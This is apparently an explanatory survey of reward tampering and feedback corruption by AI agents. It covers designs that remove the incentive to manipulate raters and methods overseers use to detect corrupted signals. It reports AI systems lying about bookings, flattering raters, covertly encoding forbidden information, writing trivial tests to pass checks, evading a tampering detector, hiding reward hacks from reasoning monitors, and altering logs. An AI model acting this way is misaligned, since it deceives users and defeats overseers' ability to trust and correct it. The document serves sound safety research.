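The other way is to use a *counterfactual* reward function, the one that people's feedback would have produced if a safe policy had been in control. Armstrong and colleagues compare this to telling an agent to maximise whatever reward would have been written in an envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can write in the envelope, but that doesn't change what would have been there otherwise. For the booking assistant, the safe policy could be to report every result in a standard sentence. Only 20% of travellers would have approved of a failure reported that way, so presenting it differently doesn't increase the assistant's reward.

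This method worked well in the grid. In one test, each parent was equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, and the correct goal was the one the mother would name. The ordinary agent asked the father because he was nearer, and averaged 2.45 points when scored on the correct goal. The counterfactual agent walked further to ask the mother and scored 5.0.

Everitt and colleagues point out that a counterfactual agent may ignore a real correction if no one would have made it under the safe policy. Both kinds of agent also have a reason to seek more information, and might interrogate people forcefully to get it. Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. This seriously restricts companies that keep revising how they collect and use ratings.

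### When the person who gives feedback also acts

Everitt and colleagues' proofs for these designs assume that the reward function and the feedback are *private*, meaning they affect the world only through the agent's actions. This assumption is reasonable for a number stored in a program, but much less so for a person.

One problem is that other people may see the feedback. If a travel company publishes its ratings, a good rating attracts customers, and the assistant may gain from those customers even if it never learns from the rating.

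A more basic problem is that the beliefs and wants behind someone's feedback also affect what they do. Suppose a traveller has to reach New York for a conference, and the assistant predicts that they will oversleep. It could make them terrified of missing flights, so that they arrive at the airport four hours early:

message → fear → early arrival → completed trip → reward

The traveller's original wishes favour reaching the conference, so an assistant that judges the future by those wishes still has a reason to frighten the traveller. A counterfactual reward function has the same weakness. Both designs stop the assistant from choosing an easier standard, but the assistant can still change a person to meet the original one. Everitt and colleagues accept that their assumptions often won't hold fully, and recommend judging case by case how much this matters.

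### Removing credit for effects that pass through people

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, drop the assumption that the person affects nothing else. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for it and easy to do harm by influencing it deliberately. A person's political beliefs are an example. The agent then maximises

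U(a, Z under ā),

the reward that its action a would bring if the delicate variables Z took the values they would have had under a default action ā. It gets no credit for anything it achieves by changing Z.

In a small demonstration, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path is worth 1 point and the short path 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and scores 10. With a path-specific objective, the agent evaluates its plans as if the person would stay on the path, so pushing adds nothing to a plan's score and the agent takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short path. The objective removes the agent's incentive to push the person, but doesn't make it protect the person's position or help them out of the water.

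For the booking assistant, let the default message be an honest admission of failure. The objective then counts every message after a failed booking as if 20% of travellers approved, so the score is 0.69 whatever the assistant writes. Booking more tickets still pays. With a success rate of 80%, the score would be

0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.76.

The designer has to remove the correct arrow from the diagram. The assistant's message and the ticket both affect the rating through the traveller's opinion, so removing every path through that opinion would also remove the reward for tickets. Removing only the arrow from message to opinion keeps that reward, but the assistant then gets no reward for clearly explaining how to get a refund.

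This design is safe only if the delicate variables are *stable*, meaning that unmotivated behaviour is unlikely to harm them. Farquhar and colleagues compare them to a puzzle box that opens easily if someone presses in the right places but survives careless handling. A language model may harm people even without a motive to do so. For example, a model that picked up a habit of flattery from its training texts may keep flattering people even though the objective gives it no reason to.

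The researchers tested path-specific objectives in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, treating users' interests as delicate. They tried three ways of estimating how interests would otherwise develop. All three slowed the change in interests by similar amounts, without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. But interests still changed. Even random recommendations changed them somewhat, because the simulated users always became fonder of what they saw. Context swapping slowed the change at first but led to more change in the end.

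The calculation is also harder outside a simulation, because nobody can observe how the same traveller behaves both with and without persuasion. Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments alone cannot identify such effects over more than one step, so a designer needs further assumptions or a good simulator of people.

### Charging for changes in preferences

A designer may instead let the agent gain from changing people but penalize it for doing so. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) train a model on users' past choices to predict how their preferences would develop under a new recommender. They compare the predicted changes with two "safe shifts" that they trust not to be very harmful. In one, the user keeps their initial preferences, and in the other, the user's preferences develop under random recommendations.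 The recommender's objective is the sum of how engaging its choices are under the user's current preferences and under the preferences from each safe shift.

The researchers tested this on simulated users whose preferences are points on a circle. Users with preferences in certain regions choose more predictably, so a recommender can get more engagement by shifting users' preferences toward those regions. The table shows total engagement by each standard. Rounding causes small differences in the sums.

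| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences with random feed | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Plans ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Looks one step ahead, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Plans ahead, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The penalty cut the planning recommender's engagement by about 30%, but its choices suited users' initial preferences much better. The higher sum is less impressive than it looks because the researchers trained the penalised recommenders to maximise it.

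They also trained recommenders on the learned model of users, as a company would have to. The penalty still worked, giving a sum of 15.52. The model ranked the two recommenders correctly, but it estimated the sum for the unpenalised, manipulative one at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36.

In the booking example, this kind of penalty weakens the incentive without removing it. Suppose the three standards count equally, and 20% of travellers would approve of having no ticket by either safe standard. Admitting a failure then scores 0.20. Talking the traveller out of the trip scores

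(0.80 + 0.20 + 0.20) / 3 = 0.40.

The gain from persuasion falls from 60 points to 20. That is small enough to remove the incentive to persuade if the assistant has a decent alternative, such as a later flight that would score 0.50 by all three standards, but not if it has nothing else to offer.

The penalty can also discourage welcome changes. A maths tutor would lose points for making a bored pupil enthusiastic, because the pupil would have rated the lessons lower with their initial preferences or with those they would have developed from randomly chosen exercises. Carroll and colleagues accept this drawback for the sake of caution.

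### Asking about something the agent did not do

*Decoupled approval* changes which action the feedback is about. An agent is normally rated on the action it took, so an action that corrupts the rating is credited with the corrupted rating. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues have the agent draw two actions independently from the same policy. The agent carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other, called the *query*. Training then makes the query more or less likely according to the supervisor's approval, which is meant to reflect the action's long-term consequences.

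Suppose a traveller would give 0.6 to an honest admission of failure and 0.2 to being talked out of the trip. The assistant actually sends flattery, which raises every score the traveller gives by 0.3. The scores become 0.9 and 0.5, so the honest admission still leads by 0.4. The flattery gets no credit for the increase, because the assistant did not ask the traveller to rate it. Uesato and colleagues prove that decoupling removes the incentive to tamper if every corruption adds the same amount to the feedback whatever the query is.

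They tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D world that Kumar and colleagues built to study tampering. Most simulations deliver rewards through a channel the agent cannot touch, but in REALab the feedback is the distance between two blocks that the agent can push or carry. The task was to collect small apples worth 1 point each, then unlock a door and take a large apple worth 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
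|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary learning with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Training with a secure reward channel | 6% | 14.8 |

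Agents with a secure channel had nothing to gain from tampering, yet they still disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes. The best decoupled agent tampered no more than they did. The penalty failed, although the detector had caught all the tampering by an earlier agent. The new agent learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and escaped detection in 46% of episodes.

These results depend on unusually good feedback. The approval came from a neural network that had learned the task with access to the true rewards, and training took roughly 100 million steps. A human supervisor would also have to judge actions that never happened. A traveller asked whether they would approve of the message "Your ticket is booked" needs to know whether the ticket is booked.

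REALab includes lasting corruption. If the agent moves one block, the change lasts only until the next reading, while moving a second block makes all later readings wrong. Kumar and colleagues intend lasting corruption to represent changes in a user's preferences. But moving the second block shifts all later feedback by the same amount, as if a rater had become more generous about everything.

Persuasion usually raises approval for some actions more than others. Suppose the assistant convinces a traveller that flying is dangerous. The traveller's approval for being talked out of trips rises from 0.2 to 0.8, while their approval for the assistant admitting a failure stays at 0.6. Asking about a message the assistant did not send no longer helps, because the persuaded traveller judges both messages. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise approval specifically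 for themselves, break their assumption. They suspect that the method can tolerate such actions if they are rare enough, but if the effect lasts, even one persuasive conversation could distort many later ratings. It would probably be safer to ask someone who has never talked to the assistant.

### Rewarding one step at a time

In REALab, agents that learned from approval of their own actions tampered much less than ordinary agents, even without decoupling. They maximised approval one step at a time, so they moved the blocks if they came across them but did not go looking for them. *Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (MONA), which Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested partly on language models, relies on the same effect. Instead of adding up all expected later rewards, a MONA agent maximises only

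immediate reward + approval,

where the approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only ones whose steps look sensible to the overseer in advance.

In one experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it got lower measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. The researchers gave both versions the same feedback, so the difference came from how far ahead training counted rewards.

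In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The ordinary agent learned to covertly encode nationality in the tone of the summary, for example by describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA agent did about as well as is possible without using nationality.

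In a third test, an agent on a grid had to push one block into a hole in view of a camera. Agents that planned far enough ahead used one block to hide the hole from the camera and then pushed in both blocks, but the MONA agent did not.

The overseer must not base approval on what happens afterwards. When the researchers approved summaries based on the decisions a fixed copy of the model made from them, the agent learned to signal nationality to that copy. A company would make the same mistake if it approved the booking assistant's messages based on the ratings that followed.

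MONA also prevents an agent from learning good strategies that its overseer does not understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. An overseer would probably have rejected the move, which experts first took for a blunder and later admired. Because of this drawback, the researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, which they thought had limited potential for harm.

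If each message is a step, MONA removes the booking assistant's incentive to wear travellers down over ten messages or to spend months steering them towards easy routes. But the incentive could return if the company kept whichever version of the assistant earned the best ratings over several months, as in the outer training loops that Krueger and colleagues studied.

Under MONA, the assistant can still win approval with a single persuasive message. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent has no incentive to control later rewards, but it still has an incentive to control the approval for its current action. Falsely saying "Your ticket is booked" takes one step, and so does most flattery. An overseer needs to see the booking system's reply to reject the lie, so a traveller who sees only the message cannot. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise designers to make steps no larger than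 the overseer can judge accurately, and to combine MONA with other ways of improving that judgement.

### Rating after the consequences

A designer can let evaluators see how advice turned out instead of asking them to predict how useful it will be. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version called *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation*. A simulated user talks to the assistant and makes a decision, a language model simulates the outcome, and the evaluator sees that outcome before giving a rating. Even if the simulation is inaccurate, the assistant has no reason to distort it, provided that the simulator doesn't see the conversation.

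Their main test used a shopping assistant. Users could buy one of three products or nothing, and had to ask the assistant about the products' features. Buying nothing had a utility of 0, and buying a product that did not meet the user's requirement had a utility of −1. The utility of buying a suitable product was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $400 when a suitable product cost $300 scored 0.75.

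The researchers trained small Llama models on 10,000 comparisons, with a larger Llama model playing the users and simulating the outcomes. When users rated the conversation immediately, their satisfaction rose during training, but their average utility fell below zero, meaning they would have done better to buy nothing. In one case, the assistant claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. When users gave their ratings after seeing the simulated outcomes, satisfaction and utility rose together, and the assistant correctly said that none of the televisions had 8K resolution. Showing evaluators more of the outcome improved the results further.

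The effects extended beyond shopping to a benchmark of truthful answers, where training on immediate ratings lowered the model's score and hindsight training raised it. Liang and colleagues also tested the assistants with people online and found that hindsight training improved both users' utility and satisfaction.

Hindsight works well against the booking assistant's lies. Suppose travellers rate it after they reach the airport, and only 5% of those without the promised ticket still give a thumbs-up. Claiming success then scores

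0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.645,

which is below the 0.69 for honesty. But a traveller who no longer wants to visit New York may spend a pleasant weekend at home and still give a thumbs-up. Talking people out of trips would still score 0.87, so training would favour it, as it did when Williams and colleagues filtered out false claims.

Farquhar and colleagues, who developed MONA, object that rewarding an agent for consequences can teach it plans that nobody understands. Their example is the loan assistant that signalled nationality to a fixed copy of itself. A similar problem could arise with hindsight simulation, because the simulated user's decision has to depend on what the assistant says. Farquhar and colleagues would rather rely on foresight and find other ways to prevent deception within a single step.

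A designer can't fully follow both approaches, because MONA excludes consequences from the approval and hindsight includes them. Hindsight seems more useful for an assistant that answers one question at a time, because the tricks that most improve its evaluation take only one message. MONA becomes more valuable as agents carry out longer tasks and have more opportunities to set up a favourable evaluation.

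### The four routes compared

In the table, "yes" means a design removes the incentive for that kind of influence if the condition in the last column holds. The design that judges by the current reward function is marked "partly" for records and for who reports because it protects later updates to the function, but not the information the function already uses. Hindsight is marked "partly" for who reports because recruited evaluators can rate every simulated case, whereas real customers may leave before the consequences appear.

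| Design | Beliefs | Wants | Record | Who reports | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current reward function, ignoring future changes | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Changing people brings no other advantage |
| Uninfluenceable learning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The agent correctly models how people give feedback, and changing them brings no other advantage |
| Path-specific objective | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The designer removes the right paths, and side effects are harmless |
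| Penalty on preference shift | No | Partly | No | No | The model of users is accurate |
| Decoupled approval | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Influence changes approval of every action equally |
| MONA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The influence takes more than one step |
| Hindsight feedback | Yes | No | No | Partly | The consequences reveal the truth |

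## How could an overseer detect a corrupted signal?

All of these designs depend on conditions that can fail, and the people best placed to report a failure are often the ones the agent has influenced. A traveller who wrongly believes they have a ticket has no reason to complain yet. A user who has come to love addictive games is unlikely to report that an assistant changed their tastes. Asking raters whether anything is wrong therefore relies on judgement that the agent may have corrupted.

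### Raters who missed a swap

People can miss even crude interference with their answers. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested raters for *choice blindness*, the failure to notice when someone swaps your choice for the option you rejected. In the original choice blindness experiment, people chose between photographs of faces and noticed only 13% of the swaps.

Wu recruited 50 people online for an ordinary RLHF task. Each compared 20 pairs of AI answers, picked the better one in each pair, and explained half of these choices on a separate page. Four times, that page showed the answer the person had rejected, under a heading that labeled it as their choice. Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 people never objected. One participant rejected an answer that wrongly called Lucifer a planet, then praised it as "specific and accurate" when it appeared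 as their own choice.

People didn't necessarily forget 91% of their choices. In about a third of the swaps, the explanation fitted the answer the person had really chosen, so they may have remembered it without noticing or mentioning the switch. The page also never showed the two answers side by side. Either way, a company that stores only the choice would record the wrong one. Nine participants who had not objected to any swap described the manipulation in a questionnaire at the end, so it can help to ask people directly.

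Because the experimenter made the swaps, the study shows how easily people overlook a false record but doesn't measure how often they would notice an AI system flattering them. Still, it is a reason not to treat an absence of complaints as evidence that ratings are sound.

Replacing the raters with language models would create other problems. Wu told 15 models that they had preferred the answer they had actually rejected. Nine nearly always corrected the mistake, but some relied on rereading their own reasoning. When DeepSeek-R1 couldn't see its earlier reasoning, it accepted the false choice 52% of the time, up from 1.5%. When Wu instead said that the other answer was much better and asked the models to reconsider, the typical model switched about 91% of the time.

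### Bad labels and good accuracy

Wu then trained reward models on 160,800 human comparisons after randomly swapping the preferred and rejected answers in some of them. The *reward margin* is how much higher the model scores preferred answers than rejected ones, on average. It fell by half when Wu swapped the answers in about 16% of the comparisons for a small model and 33% for a larger one. *Pairwise accuracy*, the share of test pairs in which the model gives the preferred answer the higher score, barely changed.

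A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Reward models of this kind learn a difference in scores that matches the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one answer to another. Suppose raters prefer answer A to answer B 90% of the time. The difference is then ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20. If someone swaps 20% of the labels, A wins

0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 74%

of the recorded comparisons, and the difference falls to ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.05. A is still ahead, so a measure that only asks which answer scores higher registers no change.

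Two statistical checks did find the corruption. One compared several reward models trained on the corrupted labels with several trained on the original labels, and detected even a 10% swap. The other, McNemar's test, compared just two models on the same test pairs by counting the pairs that only one of them got right. The table gives results for the small model.

| Labels swapped | Fall in pairwise accuracy | How often McNemar's test found the corruption |
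|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 64% |
| 20% | 2.5 points | 100% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 100% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 100% |

Wu points out that these checks require training several models or having a reference known to be clean, and companies normally have neither. A reward model's own scores can't replace these checks. Wu had the corrupted models choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. When half the labels had been swapped, a clean reward model rated the chosen answers no higher than random ones, but the corrupted model's own scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from.

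Steering could be harder to find than random swaps. If an agent persuades raters to approve of the same bad behaviour every time, the reward model may learn to prefer that behaviour by a wide margin. Wu also left the labels on the test pairs unchanged, whereas a company might get its test labels from the same influenced raters. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs closest in quality almost destroyed the reward signal, while swapping them on the 30% with the clearest winners left it mostly intact. A little persuasion is probably also most likely to change a rater's verdict when the pair is close in quality.

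### Six checks and what they miss

An overseer needs evidence the agent has not influenced. The most direct evidence is a held-out measure of the outcome, such as an airline's count of the tickets it issued. This exposes false claims of success, altered records and missing complaints. Comparing the tickets with travellers' original requests also exposes an assistant that talks them out of their trips, but not one that has gradually changed what they request.

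Raters who have never interacted with the agent can judge a random sample of its work. The agent has had no chance to befriend them, wear them down or change their tastes, and they rate every case in the sample, including those where the user never responded. They can still believe a false statement in the transcript, as many of Wen and colleagues' evaluators did, so they need to see the booking system's reply as well as the assistant's message. They may also be unable to tell whether a traveller had good reasons for cancelling a trip.

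The overseer can also assign people at random to use the agent or an alternative. Both groups should then judge the same thing. Suppose a school assigns half its pupils to an AI maths tutor and half to a human teacher, and later shows everyone the same recorded lessons. If the AI tutor's pupils rate those lessons 9 out of 10 and the others rate them 5, the AI tutor has changed how its pupils rate lessons. The ratings in OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update could not have shown this kind of change, because each group rated the answers of the version it was using.

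Random assignment also helps to show who has stopped reporting. Suppose an overseer randomly assigns 1,000 travellers to each of two assistants. With assistant A, 200 leave a rating and 90% of the ratings are positive. With assistant B, 400 leave a rating and 70% are positive. Assistant A has the higher share of positive ratings, but only 180 of its travellers said they were satisfied, compared with 280 of B's. Depending on what the travellers who left no rating think, the share of satisfied travellers could be from 18% to 98% for A and from 28% to 88% for B. The overseer would have to contact some of those travellers to narrow these ranges.

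Like hindsight feedback in training, asking for a rating again after a delay catches lies that later events expose, but not lasting changes in what people want. Persuasion can also outlast the delay, as some of it did in Hackenburg and colleagues' study. People may also stick to an answer they mistakenly believe they gave. Wu cites earlier research in which people who wrongly believed they had chosen a face went on to prefer it in later choices.

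An agent that corrupts the record through people usually has to ask someone to change it. The overseer can log every request to edit a test, close a complaint or switch off monitoring, along with the reason given and who approved it. Someone other than the approver can then check a sample of approved requests against the specification. This would catch the coding agent that misquotes a specification to get a sound test removed, but not an agent that only flatters its reviewers. The agent must not be able to edit the log, since the agent in AISI's test altered its earlier activity when someone challenged it. Requests made in a private chat or a phone call may never appear in the log.

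The last check is to send the agent two requests that differ only in one trait of the user and compare its responses. For example, one traveller mentions always confirming bookings with the airline, and the other says they trust the assistant completely. If the booking fails in both cases but the assistant admits it only to the first traveller, the overseer has found targeted deception without needing any ratings. Standard benchmarks missed this kind of steering in Williams and colleagues' experiment. The comparison cannot detect an assistant that misleads everyone equally, or one that targets a trait the overseer didn't think to test. Some differences are also harmless, such as giving a beginner a simpler explanation than an expert.

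In the table, "partly" means that the check catches some cases under the conditions described above.

| Check | Beliefs | Wants | Record | Who reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out measure | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Raters who never met the agent | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Randomly assigned exposure | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Ratings repeated after a delay | Partly | No | No | No |
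| Logs of requests for changes | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Matched users | If targeted | If targeted | If targeted | If targeted |

Changes in what people want are the hardest to check for. An overseer can reliably detect that an agent has caused them only by randomly assigning who gets access to the agent, and this has to begin before the agent has influenced everyone. A company that launches an assistant to all its users at once loses its comparison group.

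### How averages hide steering

A comparison can also fail because the overseer averages over too many people. Suppose that after a failed booking, 20% of users give a thumbs-up, and that steering raises this to 80%, but only among the 2% of users who are gameable. The average becomes

0.98 × 20% + 0.02 × 80% = 21.2%.

A common rule of thumb says how many ratings each of two groups must provide to have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level:

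n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/δ²

Here p is the midpoint of the two rates and δ is the difference between them. To detect the change from 20% to 21.2%, an overseer needs

16 × 0.206 × 0.794 / 0.012² ≈ 18,000

ratings per group. Among gameable users alone, the change is from 20% to 80%, and the overseer needs only

16 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.6² ≈ 11,

or about a dozen. The required number rises with the square of the dilution, so if only 1% of users were gameable, the overseer would need about four times as many ratings from the whole population.

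The 18,000 ratings also have to come from failed bookings. If the assistant fails on 30% of requests and everyone leaves a rating, collecting them takes 60,000 requests per group. An overseer who did not separate failures from successes would see the overall score rise only from 69% to 69.36%, and would need about 260,000 ratings per group to detect the change. Knowing which bookings failed therefore cuts the number of requests needed by more than three quarters.

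A large company can easily collect 260,000 ratings, but it would probably mistake the slightly higher approval rate for an improvement in the agent. A rise in approval among users whose bookings failed should look more suspicious, since they still have no ticket, but it could have an innocent explanation, such as a clearer apology.

About 2,000 requests would include a dozen failed bookings by gameable users, so the data needed to find the problem may already exist, but the overseer has to know which users to group together. An overseer could divide users by 100 traits and test each group, but at the 5% level about five groups would raise a false alarm by chance. A threshold strict enough to prevent most false alarms would require about 26 ratings in each group instead of about 11. Testing many traits is therefore practical, provided that one of them separates gameable users from the rest.

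### When measurements disagree

An overseer may instead look for signs of tampering in individual cases. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studies an AI system that manipulates several measurements so that they all indicate success even though the task failed. The paper calls this a *fake positive*, as opposed to a *real positive*, where the task succeeded.

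One of the four datasets contains short computer programs that describe a robber and a protector acting on a vault that holds a diamond. Three measurements report whether the vault's contents are shiny, whether they are hard and whether their description includes the word "Diamond". In a fake positive, all three measurements are positive even though the diamond is gone. For example, other code might tamper with the readings for shine and description before the robber swaps the diamond for an equally hard rock.

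The detector starts with a *trusted set* of simple cases, in which people can be confident that nobody has tampered with the measurements, and a larger *untrusted set*, in which some measurements are false but nobody has marked which ones. The researchers train a language model to predict the measurements from a description of what happened. To predict them well, the model may have to represent whether the diamond is still there and whether something has interfered with the readings. The researchers then try to extract that information from the model's internal activity.

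One detection method uses examples of failed tampering. If one camera shows a diamond and another shows an empty vault, something has probably interfered with a camera. Researchers train a simple classifier to distinguish cases with conflicting measurements from trusted cases. They then apply it to cases in which every measurement is positive, hoping that successful tampering will resemble failed tampering inside the model.

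This method beat simple baselines on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, where the task was to tell whether a program was correct or merely passed its tests, none of the new techniques beat them. Roger and colleagues note that a conflict is weak evidence there, because an honest mistake can also make a program pass some tests and fail others. They used fixed datasets, so they did not test the detector against an agent that was learning to evade it.

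The dataset of invented stories comes closest to tampering through people. An AI has to reach a profit target, and an auditor checks the result by visiting the bank's website, phoning the bank and analysing the transactions. In one story, the AI plans to forge the website and send the auditor a deceptive email so that the auditor trusts the forged site. If the auditor phones the real bank, the bank's answer will contradict the site. The conflict-based method did best on these stories too, but it was far from perfect.

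The method is weaker when the measurements are several answers from one person. A traveller who wrongly believes they have a ticket will say the booking succeeded, the assistant was honest and they would use it again. These answers agree because they depend on the same false belief, so they are not independent measurements. The overseer needs at least one answer from another source, such as the airline.

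People can also disagree without any tampering. One traveller may rate a night flight a success and another a failure, so conflicting ratings are much weaker evidence of tampering than conflicting camera footage. And if an assistant has changed what someone wants, there may be no hidden fact, such as whether a diamond is present, for a detector to find. Roger and colleagues expect the approach to work for concrete outcomes that people can measure soon afterwards.

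A person is a better sensor than a camera in one respect, because a person who resists an agent's attempt at persuasion can describe it, as the matplotlib maintainer Scott Shambaugh did at length. Suppose 20% of an agent's attempts fail, and one in ten of the people who resist reports the attempt. Each attempt then has a 2% chance of producing a report, and the chance of at least one report in 200 attempts is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. An overseer may therefore learn more by investigating a single strange complaint than by waiting for the average rating to fall.

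### Help from a second AI

Raters might also make fewer mistakes if another AI system pointed out errors in the answers they were rating. In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. Researchers often compare this with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for an answer that may be right or wrong, much like an assistant whose claims nobody challenges.

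Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested both methods with claims about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. They ran five experiments with 507 people in all, and arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each claim in three short turns. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

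Debate helped, but judges who read one still chose the wrong answer about 42% of the time. Combining several judges in a weighted vote worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carried over to related questions, but that improvement, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant.

An earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), reports a smaller benefit. Debate improved people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%. In the two studies in *Confirmation bias* (2025), the methods designed to help human judges did no better overall than simply letting them consult the model. That model was already highly accurate, which left less room for improvement.

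Results for AI judges are mixed. In Carro and colleagues' tests without planted beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this may be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) finds that debate helps in a setting closer to training, where a weaker model scores a stronger model's answers after seeing a critic's argument. But it also cites research on four oversight games, including debate, in which oversight succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

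A critic of the booking assistant could tell the traveller about the error message if it had access to the booking system. Without that access, it would have little evidence except the assistant's wording. A critic is also less useful when an assistant has changed what someone wants, because there may be no correct answer to defend.

Debate is also vulnerable to the problem it is meant to solve. If developers train the debaters to win, the judge's verdict is each debater's evaluation signal, so each gains by influencing the judge. The method works only if the opponent can expose a misleading argument and the judge understands the rebuttal. Carro and colleagues cite an experiment in which training with a weaker AI judge improved mathematical accuracy but also taught debaters to exploit the judge. But they also cite evidence that training through debate reduced reward hacking compared with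 a standard method that uses AI feedback.

A second AI can read conversations and report manipulation to the overseer. *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions* (Pi, Becker and Bettison, 2025) tested this with assistants instructed to steer simulated users towards bad decisions. When asked for a yes or no, the monitor almost never flagged an honest assistant but missed 73% of the manipulative ones. When it instead scored manipulation from 0 to 10, with a threshold of 2, it missed only 20%. The researchers chose the threshold that worked best on their own data, so it may do worse on other data. Assistants that planned their approach got lower manipulation scores and more compliance from the simulated users.

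### Why a detector should not become a training target

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and that reasoning can reveal a plan that the final message hides. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) found that a language model monitoring an agent caught reward hacking in coding tasks much better when it could read the agent's reasoning than when it saw only the agent's actions and outputs. An assistant that steers people might similarly write in its reasoning that a traveller is unlikely to check the booking.

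A developer who finds such notes may want to penalise the model for writing them. Google reported in October 2026 that it had done so by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that a penalty for taking shortcuts had also been affecting a model's written reasoning. Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), analyses the effect in a small training run that was not part of any released model.

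*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures showing that, over the course of training, words associated with hacking became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run in which the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This suggests that the penalty made the model less likely to mention its hacks.

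Suppose the signs in the solutions track the number of hacks, and that there were 100 hacks at the start. The model would have disclosed about 89 of them and left about 11 undisclosed. By the end there would be 126 hacks, about 80 disclosed and 46 undisclosed. An overseer who counted only the disclosed hacks would see them fall by about 10%, although the total had risen by a quarter and the number of undisclosed hacks had quadrupled. *The Most Forbidden Technique*, by thezvi, quotes an abstract in which OpenAI's researchers had already warned that training directly on reasoning can teach agents to hide their intent while they continue to misbehave.

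The run involved shortcuts on tasks, not influencing people, but the same thing could happen with any detector an agent can satisfy without changing its behaviour. If training penalises an assistant whenever a monitor finds flattery, the assistant can stop flattering people or learn flattery that the monitor misses. In REALab, the agent penalised for detected tampering learned to tamper in small steps.

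Roger and colleagues nevertheless propose using a detector to train AI systems not to tamper, and hope that the detector would keep working. Whether it would probably depends on what it measures. A model can easily evade a detector that looks for a particular word in its reasoning by leaving that word out, but an assistant cannot easily make an airline report a ticket that does not exist. A company could reasonably reward the assistant for tickets, as long as it used a separate measure, kept out of training, to check whether travellers still wanted the trips.

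Choosing between finished versions of an agent also puts pressure on the detector, even if no version trains against it. Suppose a monitor never raises a false alarm but misses 20% of the versions that steer people, and a company keeps retraining until a version passes. If half of all new versions steer people, then

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17%

of the versions that pass will do so. If the training rewards steering so strongly that 90% of versions learn it, the figure rises to 64%. The same pass from the same monitor is much weaker evidence in the second company, which should find out why its training keeps producing versions that steer people before it trains another one.
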